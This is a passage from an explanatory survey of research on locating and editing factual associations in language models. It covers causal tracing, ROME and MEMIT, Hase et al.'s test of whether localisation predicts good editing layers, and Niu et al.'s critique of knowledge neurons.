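where t is the vector for the old answer's token and t′ the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases. The same operation on randomly chosen neurons never succeeded. They called these studies preliminary and left open whether a transformer can use what it stores in a more general way, such as for reasoning. Others have since extended the search for knowledge neurons to models that process images as well as text, as in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025).

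### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues examined only the units at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and found most of their neurons in the top layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position and layer of GPT-2 XL. Their method, *causal tracing*, requires three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the right answer is "Seattle":

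- In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer identify the subject properly, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the *restored run*, they add the same noise but reset one activation vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

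If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector must carry information that the model can use to produce the answer. The measure is

tracing effect = P(o | corrupted subject, clean vector restored) − P(o | corrupted subject),

where o is the true object. Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), give real probabilities for this prompt, with "Seattle" at 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose that restoring the activations at some layer brought it back to 0.480, which is an invented figure. The tracing effect would be 0.480 − 0.001 = 0.479. The most that any restoration could normally recover is 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922, so this one would recover about 52 per cent of what the noise removed.

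Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.47 per cent in the corrupted run. The effect was large in two places. The first, which they call the *late site*, is the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. This is unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction from the vector at that token. The second, the *early site*, is the last token of the subject ("le", in the case of the Needle) in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, raised the right answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

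They then restored the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. At the early site, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring a single layer's outputs generally had a negligible effect, so for these tests they had to restore those of ten neighbouring layers at a time, about a fifth of the model. The early site is therefore quite broad.

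Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers at the early site process information or only pass it on. They restored a vector at the last subject token as before, but kept all the MLP outputs at that token as they had been in the corrupted run. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring those in higher layers still worked. This suggests that the clean vectors in low layers help only because the MLP layers above them process them further. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern.

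Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on these results. The model gathers the subject's name at the last token of that name. MLP layers in the middle of the network take the vector at that token as input and add properties of the subject, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

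Individual facts do not always fit the average pattern. When the model recalls who makes Windows Media Player, "Windows" is the decisive token and "Player" matters little. For some prompts, no token in the subject's name has a strong effect. The average pattern also depends on sufficiently strong noise, because weak noise hardly lowers the probability of the right answer and leaves little to recover. But the pattern persisted with other kinds of strong noise, and in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters.

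Meng and colleagues went further and conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of its middle MLP layers. If so, the exact layer matters less than talk of locating a fact suggests.

### Rank-One Model Editing

Causal tracing restores activations, so by itself it shows where information about the answer is present during a run, but not which weights put it there. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues edited them with a method they call *Rank-One Model Editing*, or ROME.

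ROME also treats the MLP layer as a key-value memory, but in a different sense from Geva and colleagues. It considers only the second matrix, W_out. A *key* is now the whole list of activations h that goes into this matrix, and a *value* is the vector m that comes out. A fact about the Needle would then depend on a pattern across all the units and wouldn't need a unit of its own. The idea comes from work by Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson in 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, states that any linear transformation can be considered an associative memory.

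Suppose that a matrix W already maps many old keys, the columns of K, to their values, the columns of V, with as little squared error as possible. We want it to map one new key k* to a new value v* exactly, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. That is, we want the Ŵ that minimises

‖ŴK − V‖², subject to Ŵk* = v*.

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) and C = KKᵀ.

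The original matrix W satisfies WC = VKᵀ, the usual condition for least squares. Adding the constraint Ŵk* = v* changes the condition to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown vector. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. The constraint then determines Λ.

A toy case has keys and values of only two numbers. Writing matrices row by row with a semicolon between rows, let W = [1 0; 0 1], which returns every key unchanged. Suppose that the old keys are (1, 0), which occurs four times, and (0, 1), which occurs once, so that C = [4 0; 0 1]. The new key is k* = (1, 1). At present W returns (1, 1) for it, and we want (6, 1). Then

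C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1),

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25,

Λ = ((6, 1) − (1, 1)) / 1.25 = (4, 0),

Ŵ = [1 0; 0 1] + [1 4; 0 0] = [2 4; 0 1].

The new matrix returns (6, 1) for the key (1, 1), as required. It also changes the outputs for the old keys, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (4, 1). The output for the common key changes by 1 and the output for the rare key by 4, because C gives more weight to errors on common keys. Without C, both outputs would change by 2.5, and the total squared error over the five old keys would be 31.25 instead of 20.

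ROME's edit is called "rank-one" because the matrix it adds to W_out is the product of one column and one row. But adding this matrix generally changes every entry of W_out, which has more than ten million entries in GPT-2 XL. So a successful edit does not identify a few particular weights within the layer.

For a real edit, the researchers need k*, v* and C. Say they want the model to place the Needle in Paris. They obtain k* by running the model on short texts that end with "The Space Needle" and averaging the activations h at the last token. They estimate C from 100,000 such activation vectors, sampled from Wikipedia text. To obtain v*, they search by gradient descent for a vector z that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP layer's output at the last subject token. The search minimises the average of

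−log P(Paris | prompt, z) + D_KL(P(· | "The Space Needle is a", z) ‖ P(· | "The Space Needle is a")).

The second term penalises changes to how the model categorises the Needle. The search doesn't alter any weights. After the search, the formula writes the pair (k*, v*) into one MLP layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL).

### How well the edits worked

Since ROME chooses v* to produce the new answer, and the formula makes the matrix return v*, the edit is almost certain to work on the original prompt. A fairer test is whether the new answer also appears when someone rewords the question, and whether similar subjects keep their old answers. Meng and colleagues built the *CounterFact* dataset to test this. Each of its 21,919 records gives a false fact to insert, two rewordings of the prompt, and ten prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is correct. For example, after an edit that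 places the Eiffel Tower outside Paris, the model should still say that the Louvre is in Paris. The dataset uses false facts because a model might already give a fairly high probability to a true one, which would make the edit too easy.

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, in per cent. The first two columns of scores show how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still gives the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects, and the last is the harmonic mean of the three. Fine-tuning trains one layer further on the new fact, and the constrained version limits how much each weight can change.

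| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning changes the target fact but also corrupts many neighbouring facts. Constrained fine-tuning preserves the neighbouring facts but often fails when the prompt is reworded. ROME does well on both neighbouring facts and reworded prompts. Dai and colleagues' method barely changes the model's answers, but they developed it for BERT, and Meng and colleagues ran another group's version of it on GPT-2 XL.

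The scores are slightly generous, because an edit counts as a success when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if some third answer is more probable than both. Text written by the edited models better shows how far an edit's effects extend. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond", a detail that was not in the edit. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues say that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

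Finally, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to rewordings best around layer 18, within the early site that causal tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". It was the strongest support so far for the link between tracing and storage. But the comparison used averages over many facts, so it could not show whether the best layer for editing a given fact was the one where tracing had found it.

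### Spreading an edit over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its performance starts to decline at about 32 repeated edits to the same model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed a successor, MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together and divides the change among several MLP layers.

Within one layer, MEMIT collects the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new values as the columns of M₁. It then adds to the matrix W₀

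Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − W₀K₁.

R is the difference between what the layer should return for the new keys and what it returns now. C₀ plays the role of C in ROME, with a multiplier that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. MEMIT minimises the total error on old and new pairs together, so it does not have to fit the new pairs exactly, as ROME does. In the toy case, with C₀ = [4 0; 0 1], the formula gives Δ = [0.56 2.22; 0 0]. For the key (1, 1), the edited matrix returns about (3.78, 1) instead of the desired (6, 1), a compromise between the new association and the old ones. A smaller multiplier on C₀ would bring the result closer to (6, 1) but change the outputs for the old keys more.

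To choose the layers, the MEMIT team ran causal tracing on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and selected the MLP layers from 3 to 8. For each new fact, they first find the vector z that the residual stream should contain at the last subject token after layer 8. If h⁸ is the vector that is there now, then the edit at layer l aims to add

r = (z − h⁸) / (8 − l + 1).

The target for the edit to layer 3 is therefore a sixth of the difference. This edit also changes the activations in every later layer, so MEMIT runs the model again before it edits layer 4, where the target is a fifth of the remaining difference. The process continues up to layer 8, where the target is all of the remainder. If every edit met its target and nothing else changed, each layer would contribute a sixth.

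After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a combined score of 85.8, compared with 50.3 for ROME applied 10,000 times in succession. The model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of the rewordings, and it kept the correct answer for 73.7 per cent of the similar subjects. For small numbers of edits, ROME's changes carried over better to rewordings.

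MEMIT's success makes it harder to say that a fact is stored in one layer. The MEMIT team thinks that a range of MLP layers jointly recall a fact, each adding something to the residual stream. This fits the causal tracing results, in which restoring one layer's MLP output had little effect but restoring ten layers' outputs had a large one. It is less clear how this view fits with the success of ROME, which changes only one of those layers. A single layer may be able to override what the others contribute, in which case installing a new fact there would not mean that the old one was stored there.

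### From editing to storage

By the end of 2022, researchers had described MLP layers as memories, developed a method for finding where a fact mattered during recall, and made edits at such places that changed the facts a model recalled. Niu and colleagues call the resulting view the *knowledge neuron thesis*. In its general form, it holds that a language model recalls facts from its MLP weights much like looking up entries in a key-value memory. Dai and colleagues assign a fact to a few units, and Meng and colleagues assign it to a pattern of activity across a whole layer, but both views are versions of the thesis.

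Both groups also supported their claims about location by changing the network at that location and observing the effect on its answer. This was common practice, and Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that tested claims about location this way. One might infer that the model must store the fact about the Space Needle in its middle MLP layers, because tracing finds the fact there and editing one of those layers changes it. Hase and colleagues and Niu and colleagues both later tested this inference.

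## Whether finding a fact tells you where to edit it: Hase et al.

Meng and colleagues concluded that factual associations in GPT models correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". If so, the best layer to edit for each fact should be the one where tracing locates it. For example, if tracing points to layer 6 for the location of the Space Needle, editing layer 6 should change that fact more effectively than editing another layer. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction in 2023 and found almost no evidence for it.

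Hase et al. did not set out to test whether finding a fact tells you where to edit it. In Daniel Filan's interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase recalls that the team could reproduce the tracing results behind ROME, but noticed that tracing pointed to later layers for about 20 per cent of facts. It seemed they could easily improve ROME by editing the later layers for those facts and the earlier layers for the rest. But they found that earlier layers were generally better places to edit, regardless of where tracing pointed.

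Meng and colleagues had compared only averages, which can hide such a mismatch. Suppose that tracing points to an early layer for 80 facts and a late layer for 20, but editing the early layer works best for all 100. Both averages favour the early layer, so they seem to confirm that tracing shows where to edit, even though it identifies the wrong layer to edit for 20 facts.

Hase et al. more broadly criticise studies that test whether a fact is stored at a location by editing the model there. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where localisation is stronger, that the change could only be made by editing that location, or that no other location would have been better.

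### Measuring both sides

The experiment used GPT-J, the 28-layer model that the MEMIT team had used. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the CounterFact dataset and kept the facts for which GPT-J produced the right object within the first 36 tokens after the prompt, taking the most probable token at each step. GPT-J did so for 32.6 per cent of the prompts, which left 652 facts.

For each fact, Hase et al. ran causal tracing on the MLP layers with a window of five, so the result for layer 6 came from restoring the outputs of layers 4 to 8 together. At each layer, they took the largest effect at any token and divided it by the most that restoration could normally recover. A value of 0 means restoring those layers did nothing, and 1 means it returned the right answer to its original probability.

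These values often peaked in layers 4 to 9, the region that ROME and MEMIT edit. (The MEMIT team numbers these layers 3 to 8, apparently counting from zero.) But for many facts they peaked elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

They then used ROME to insert a false object for each fact, in separate edits at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. One record moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. Their main measure of success was the *rewrite score*,

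rewrite score = (P_after(o*) − P_before(o*)) / (1 − P_before(o*)),

where o* is the new object, "Sweden" in this case, and the two probabilities are those the model gives it before and after the edit. To take invented numbers, if the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.04 to 0.88, the score is 0.84 / 0.96 = 0.875. The edit has achieved 87.5 per cent of the largest possible increase. This is more demanding than Meng and colleagues' scores, which only compared the new answer with the old one.

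Two other scores measure the edit's effect on other prompts. The *paraphrase score* applies the same formula to rewordings of the prompt, which in CounterFact begin with some unrelated text. The *neighbourhood score* measures how little the edit changes the probability of "Sweden" for similar subjects, such as another place in Spain. It is 1 if the probability doesn't change and 0 if it changes as much as possible.

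### What predicted a successful edit

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 (a perfect match would be 1). So edits there did very slightly worse on facts that tracing associated more strongly with that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Next, Hase and colleagues compared two ways of predicting an edit's score, one from the tracing effect at the edited layer and the other from which layer it was. They fitted a linear regression for each and reported its R², which measures how much better the regression predicts the scores than always guessing the average score would:

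R² = 1 − (squared errors of the regression) / (squared errors of guessing the average).

Suppose two edits at one layer score 0.9 and 0.7, and two at another layer score 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and guessing it every time gives squared errors of 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16, a total of 0.40. If we know the layer, we can guess 0.8 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. Each guess is then off by 0.1, so the squared errors total 0.04. R² is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.90, which means the layer "explains" 90 per cent of the variance in the scores.

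For ROME's edits to GPT-J, predicting the edit score from the choice of layer gave an R² of 0.947, and predicting it from the tracing effect gave 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, even though the regression allowed the relation between tracing effect and score to differ from layer to layer. So if you know which layer someone edited, the tracing effect there explains about 0.1 per cent more of the variance in the score.

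### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Perhaps the usual editing problem is just too different from tracing. Tracing corrupts the subject and measures how far the true answer recovers, whereas ROME starts with an intact prompt and installs a false answer. Hase and colleagues call the usual problem *error injection*, and they devised four others to bring editing closer to tracing:

- *Tracing reversal* keeps the prompt intact but makes the model give whatever answer it gave when noise corrupted the subject.
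- *Fact erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer, "Spain". They tried this only on the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, since otherwise there would be little to erase.
- *Fact amplification* raises the probability of "Spain" further. The model often has room for this, even when it already answers correctly.
- *Fact forcing* adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and makes the model answer "Spain" anyway. Nobody needs such an edit in practice, but its input and its goal are both the same as in tracing.

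Hase et al. tried each problem with four methods. ROME changes one layer. MEMIT, when applied to a single fact, differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers, here five. The other two methods were constrained fine-tuning of one layer and of five. The methods that edit five layers can change exactly the five layers whose outputs tracing restores.

For each case, the table gives the R² for predicting the rewrite score from the choice of layer alone, then from the layer and the tracing effect together.

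| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.756 → 0.758 | 0.775 → 0.777 | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.677 → 0.678 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.751 → 0.752 | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.212 → 0.218 |
| Fact erasure | 0.643 → 0.646 | 0.698 → 0.700 | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.925 → 0.925 |
| Fact amplification | 0.383 → 0.393 | 0.424 → 0.436 | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.905 → 0.906 |
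| Fact forcing | 0.697 → 0.724 | 0.634 → 0.666 | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.345 → 0.354 |

(The 0.067 for tracing reversal is doubtful. Hase and colleagues say that the layer explains 58.5 per cent of the variance on average across the four new problems, and the other figures give that average only if this one is about 0.294.)

The largest gain from tracing is 3.2 percentage points, for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, and most of the others are below one point. Many of the small gains are statistically significant because the regressions use thousands of edits. Even ROME's gain of 0.1 percentage points in error injection is significant, which means only that the relation is probably not zero.

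Hase and colleagues attribute the larger gain in fact forcing to the noisy input. Fact amplification also targets the true answer, but tracing was less informative there. Whether the edit raised or lowered the probability of the true answer also made little difference. But the noise can't be enough by itself, since the gain in fact forcing was only 0.3 points for ROME and 0.9 for MEMIT. Even for fine-tuning, they advise ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

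Nor did matching the tracing window help. Methods that edited five layers were no more closely related to tracing than those that edited one.

### Other models, data and measures

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues had found the early site. Hase and colleagues edited 14 of its 48 layers and traced with a window of ten layers. For ROME, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.698 to 0.699 in error injection. The largest gain for any method was about 0.02, again in fact forcing. On ZSRE, which contains natural questions rather than sentences to complete, the choice of edited layer explained 79.5 per cent of the variance in ROME's rewrite scores and the tracing effect explained 4.2 per cent.

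They also replaced causal tracing with *representation zeroing*, which sets the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in a normal run and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls. This tests whether the model needs the information, rather than whether restoring it is enough to recover the answer, as tracing does. Zeroing did not predict edit success either.

Where a fact appears to be depends partly on the size of the tracing window, so the window needed its own check. With a window of ten, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because no layers come before it, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Restoring more layers generally has a larger effect, which favours layer 5. With narrower windows, the peaks move towards the first and last layers. However, widening the window from five layers to ten hardly changed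 the regressions for GPT-J, and the largest gain from tracing with the wider window was 3.1 points.

ROME edits at the last token of the subject, so Hase and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the tracing effect at that token instead of the largest effect at any token. They found no positive correlation at any layer. In a separate check at layer 6, they used Meng and colleagues' original measures without rescaling and found a correlation of −0.006.

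A side effect that Meng and colleagues call *essence drift* complicates the advice to edit early layers. For example, an edit that moves an island to another country might also make the model treat the island as a university campus. To estimate this drift, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write five short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much less probability the edited model assigned to them. Edits to later layers generally did better on this measure. Including it with the other three measures shrank the differences between layers and moved the best layers nearer the middle of the model. So the best layer to edit depends on what you want from the edit, even before you consider tracing results.

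### How much there was to explain

The headline R² of 0.947 is less informative than it seems. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. When almost every edit succeeds, the results hardly differ, so there is little variation for tracing to predict. This ceiling effect could produce a correlation near zero even if tracing did find the best place to edit.

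The R² of 0.947 mostly reflects the difference between the last layer, layer 28, and all the others. When Hase and colleagues predicted ROME's rewrite scores from the layer, the root-mean-square error was 0.073, so the unexplained variance is the square of that, about 0.0053. An R² of 0.947 means this is 5.3 per cent of the total variance, which is therefore about 0.10, and differences between layers account for about 0.095 of it. The other layers all average between 96 and 100 per cent, too narrow a range to produce nearly that much variance, so layer 28 must be responsible for almost all of it. For the figures to add up, its average score has to be between 0 and 5 per cent.

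Editing at layer 28 probably fails for a reason unrelated to where the model stores facts. ROME makes its change at the last token of the subject, and only attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. No attention follows the last MLP layer, so a change made there can't reach the answer.

How much this matters depends on what one expected tracing to predict. If an edit could change a fact only at a layer that holds it, edits should have failed at many layers, but they did not. The ceiling on rewrite scores doesn't explain this away, because the high scores are the evidence against the prediction. The scores could still be consistent with a weaker prediction, that edits work somewhat better where tracing finds the fact.

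The paraphrase score tests the weaker version better because, for ROME in error injection, the layer explained only 27.9 per cent of its variance, which left plenty for tracing to explain. The tracing effect explained about a thirtieth of the rest, raising the total to 30.3 per cent. This gain is much larger than the one for the rewrite score, but R² doesn't show whether a relation is positive or negative, so the gain could come from facts being harder to edit where tracing finds them. The average of the three scores gives some sign of this, since it had a somewhat negative relation to the tracing effect at most layers.

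The neighbourhood score is less useful because it hardly responds to the choice of layer, which makes it a poor test of whether tracing picks the right one. The layer explained 1.1 per cent of the score's variance, and the layer and tracing effect together explained 1.5 per cent. Almost all the variation must come from something else, possibly the similar subjects that the dataset pairs with each fact.

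Some of the other editing problems left more variance to explain. For fact forcing with MEMIT, about 65 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores remained after accounting for the layer, and tracing explained less than one percentage point of it. Together with the paraphrase results, this makes it unlikely that the ceiling alone produced the negative finding.

None of the regressions includes a term for the individual fact, so pooling the facts could hide a tendency for each one to change best near its own tracing peak. This could happen if facts that are easy to change at any layer also tend to have small tracing effects. A more direct test would be to edit every fact once at its own peak and once at a fixed layer, and compare the results on rewordings.

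### Why edits work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed at layers where tracing does not find the fact because an edit can override information from other layers. If layers 8 to 12 add information favouring "Seattle" to the residual stream, an edit to layer 5 or layer 15 might outweigh it by adding enough information favouring "Paris". They summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing would then find the layers where the fact is stored, but an edit would succeed at any layer capable of storing it.

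An alternative explanation is that the model spreads each fact across all its layers, so an edit to any layer would be in the right place. Hase et al. tested this on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak's. The tracing effect and layer together still explained only 0.2 points more of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores than the layer alone. The ceiling affects this test too, but the 74 facts did follow the general pattern.

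Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their hypothesis. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They cite an experiment in which Sumu Zhao and colleagues swapped layers in BERT. Hase told Filan, from memory, that swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy on a language task by two or three percentage points, and swapping the first and last lowered it by about 30.

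ROME's procedure may explain why its edits avoid this problem. It searches for a new value vector that works with all the layers above the edit, so it can find one vector for layer 5 and a different one for layer 15, whereas swapping layers involves no such adjustment. This would explain why many layers could hold a fact even though the model's layers are not interchangeable.

The override hypothesis also affects how we should read the results for fact erasure. Hase and colleagues expected location to matter more here, since erasing a fact seems to require finding it. But when ROME "erases" a fact, it still writes a new vector into a layer, chosen to make "Spain" improbable. This could suppress the answer without removing whatever produced it. So the experiment doesn't tell us whether deleting the original association would require knowing where it is.

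### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about the answer during a run, while editing, as they test it, shows where changing the weights best alters the answer. One result can't be inferred from the other, so their experiments do not show that tracing is wrong about where the information is.

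Hase et al. credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they note that comparing results fact by fact would give stronger evidence than averages do.

If the questions differ, a successful edit is no extra evidence that a fact was in the place someone edited. This weakens the support for many earlier claims about location, including those based on knowledge neurons. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* later examined how strong such evidence can be. Hase and colleagues also conclude more broadly that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree with this conclusion. Hase and colleagues do, however, think it unlikely that interpretability research will never improve editing.

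In his conversation with Filan, Hase went further than the paper. Filan suggested that the experiment had refuted the assumption behind it, that a fact has one location in the network. Hase agreed that the simple idea of localised information was "potentially naive" and said that "we've probably disproved that". The results don't quite support this, because we would also expect them if a fact does have one location and an edit elsewhere overrides it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check what happens to the original association after an edit, which the rewrite score doesn't measure.

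Filan also proposed that a fact might be located in a direction of the residual stream rather than in a layer. If that were true, edits at different layers should change the stream in similar ways. Hase thought nobody had tested exactly this. He wanted researchers to trace the whole sequence of steps from prompt to answer, working out what each layer reads and passes on. He still hoped this would lead to better editing methods.

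Hase et al. acknowledge several limits to their results. The facts were short English statements about a limited set of relations, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Both models were transformers, the larger with six billion parameters, and the results may not hold for bigger ones. The conclusions also depend on the particular methods used, all of which worked on whole layers. Experiments on individual units or on directions within a layer might give different results.

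David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the ROME paper, returned to the subject in a 2024 survey with Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They write that localisation can be useful for editing even without a deep understanding of the components involved, and give ROME and MEMIT as examples. In a footnote to that sentence, they acknowledge Hase and colleagues' finding that causal localisation does not identify the best places to edit. They also point out that there is still little evidence about which kinds of component are most effective to edit, and that whole layers explain little because each one does many things.

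Bau and Meng had discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase and colleagues before publication, and the survey doesn't dispute the result. The survey's two statements are compatible if "useful" means useful for designing a method. Meng and colleagues used average tracing effects to find a token and a range of layers where edits work well, and they didn't need those layers to be the best ones for every fact. But editing most other layers would have given almost as high a rewrite score, so ROME's success at those layers is little reason to think that GPT-J stores its facts there.

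## Whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge: Niu et al.

Knowing exactly which weights to change to make a model answer "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa" would not show whether those weights hold a fact about Canada or only a tendency to produce "Ottawa" after certain words. Niu and colleagues argue that the weights hold only the tendency. To show this, they searched for knowledge neurons for English grammar, switched neurons off to see whether the model changed its answer, and edited facts with ROME to see whether the model also gave answers that follow from the edited facts.

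### Neurons for singular and plural

Dai and colleagues treated a small set of high-scoring MLP units as a sign that BERT expresses a fact there. If their method finds equally small sets for things that aren't facts, the sets are weaker evidence about facts. Niu and colleagues tried the method on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a single difference makes one sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Carl cures those horses" is grammatical and "Carl cures that horses" is not. Such pairs have an advantage over facts because each has only one wrong answer, whereas many wrong cities could replace Ottawa.

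Niu et al. took 1,000 sentence pairs that test the choice between "this", "that", "these" and "those". The pairs contain 283 different combinations of one of these words and a noun, like "those horses". They inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences, then ran Dai and colleagues' search to find the units that contributed most to BERT's choice of the right word across most of the sentences.

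One unit, in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers, passed for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in the eleventh layer, passed for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this", 75 per cent of those with "that", and none of the plural ones. (These shares come from the main text of the paper. A fuller list in its appendix gives 88 and 81 per cent, which makes no difference to the argument.)

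Niu and colleagues chose the two neurons from a longer list that the search produced. The list also included a unit in the last layer that passed for 92 per cent of combinations with "this" and 90 per cent with "that", higher shares than the unit they chose. They left it out because it also scored strongly for a few combinations with "these" and switching it off did not separate singular from plural well.

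They then set the activation of each chosen unit to zero and measured the probabilities of 24 words that can come before a noun. Without the plural unit, all the words that require a plural, such as "two" and "several", became less probable, and most of those that require a singular became more probable. The search had used only four words, so the effect on the others suggests that the unit is involved in grammatical number in general. Switching off the singular unit had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

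The word "scattered" also became significantly less probable without the plural unit. English doesn't require a plural after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is correct), but the word occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the unit reflects how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

This result is weaker evidence than they suggest. Suppose the unit does signal that a noun is plural. Without that signal, BERT would treat "horses" as less clearly plural. A good predictor should then lower the probability of every word that tends to go with plurals, whether or not grammar requires a plural after it. "Scattered" should therefore become less probable on either account.

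### How alike grammar and facts look

To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues needed a measure of how consistently the same units matter from one prompt to the next. For each of n prompts, they listed the scores of all the MLP units and scaled the list to length 1. They made these lists the columns of a matrix Y and computed

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of Y. This R² is not the one that Hase and colleagues used for their regressions. The square of σ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of YᵀY, a table of the cosines between the lists. For two prompts whose lists have a cosine of 0.5,

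YᵀY = [1 0.5; 0.5 1],

which has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. So σ₁² = 1.5, and R² = (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.5. Identical lists give 1 and perpendicular lists give 0. If every pair of lists has the same positive cosine, R² equals that cosine, so we can read it roughly as an average similarity.

In BERT, eight versions of a task that matches determiners (words such as "this" and "those") to nouns had an R² between 0.55 and 0.67. For 34 factual relations, such as "capital" and "native language", R² ranged from 0.21 to 0.87. Niu and colleagues also counted how many units passed the search at its initial threshold, and measured how far they had to adjust the threshold to leave two to five units. Grammar fell within the range for facts on these measures too. The neurons for both were mostly in BERT's top layers, which counts against the common view that grammar is encoded in lower layers than meaning.

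The scores for individual relations may be unreliable. The paper lists both the relation names and the numbers of neurons for BERT in alphabetical order, with 10.462 before 2.008. This is very unlikely unless someone sorted the columns separately. If so, the scores may be matched to the wrong relations, but the overall ranges would be unaffected.

The similarity does not hold in GPT-2. Its four grammatical tasks had R² values between 0.15 and 0.24, while the lowest value for a factual relation was 0.27. Grammar also scored below every factual relation on the other two measures. In LLaMA-2, a larger model from Meta, the ranges overlapped again. The neurons for grammar were also not always in the top layers. For singular nouns in one of the GPT-2 tasks, 11 of the 14 listed neurons are in the first layer.

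Niu and colleagues suggest that models may handle grammar and facts by the same mechanism. The results support the more modest conclusion that Dai and colleagues' method finds units for predictable words of many kinds and so doesn't single out facts. This doesn't show that the units hold no knowledge. People commonly speak of knowing a language's grammar, so a defender of knowledge neurons could say that the plural unit holds some knowledge of English.

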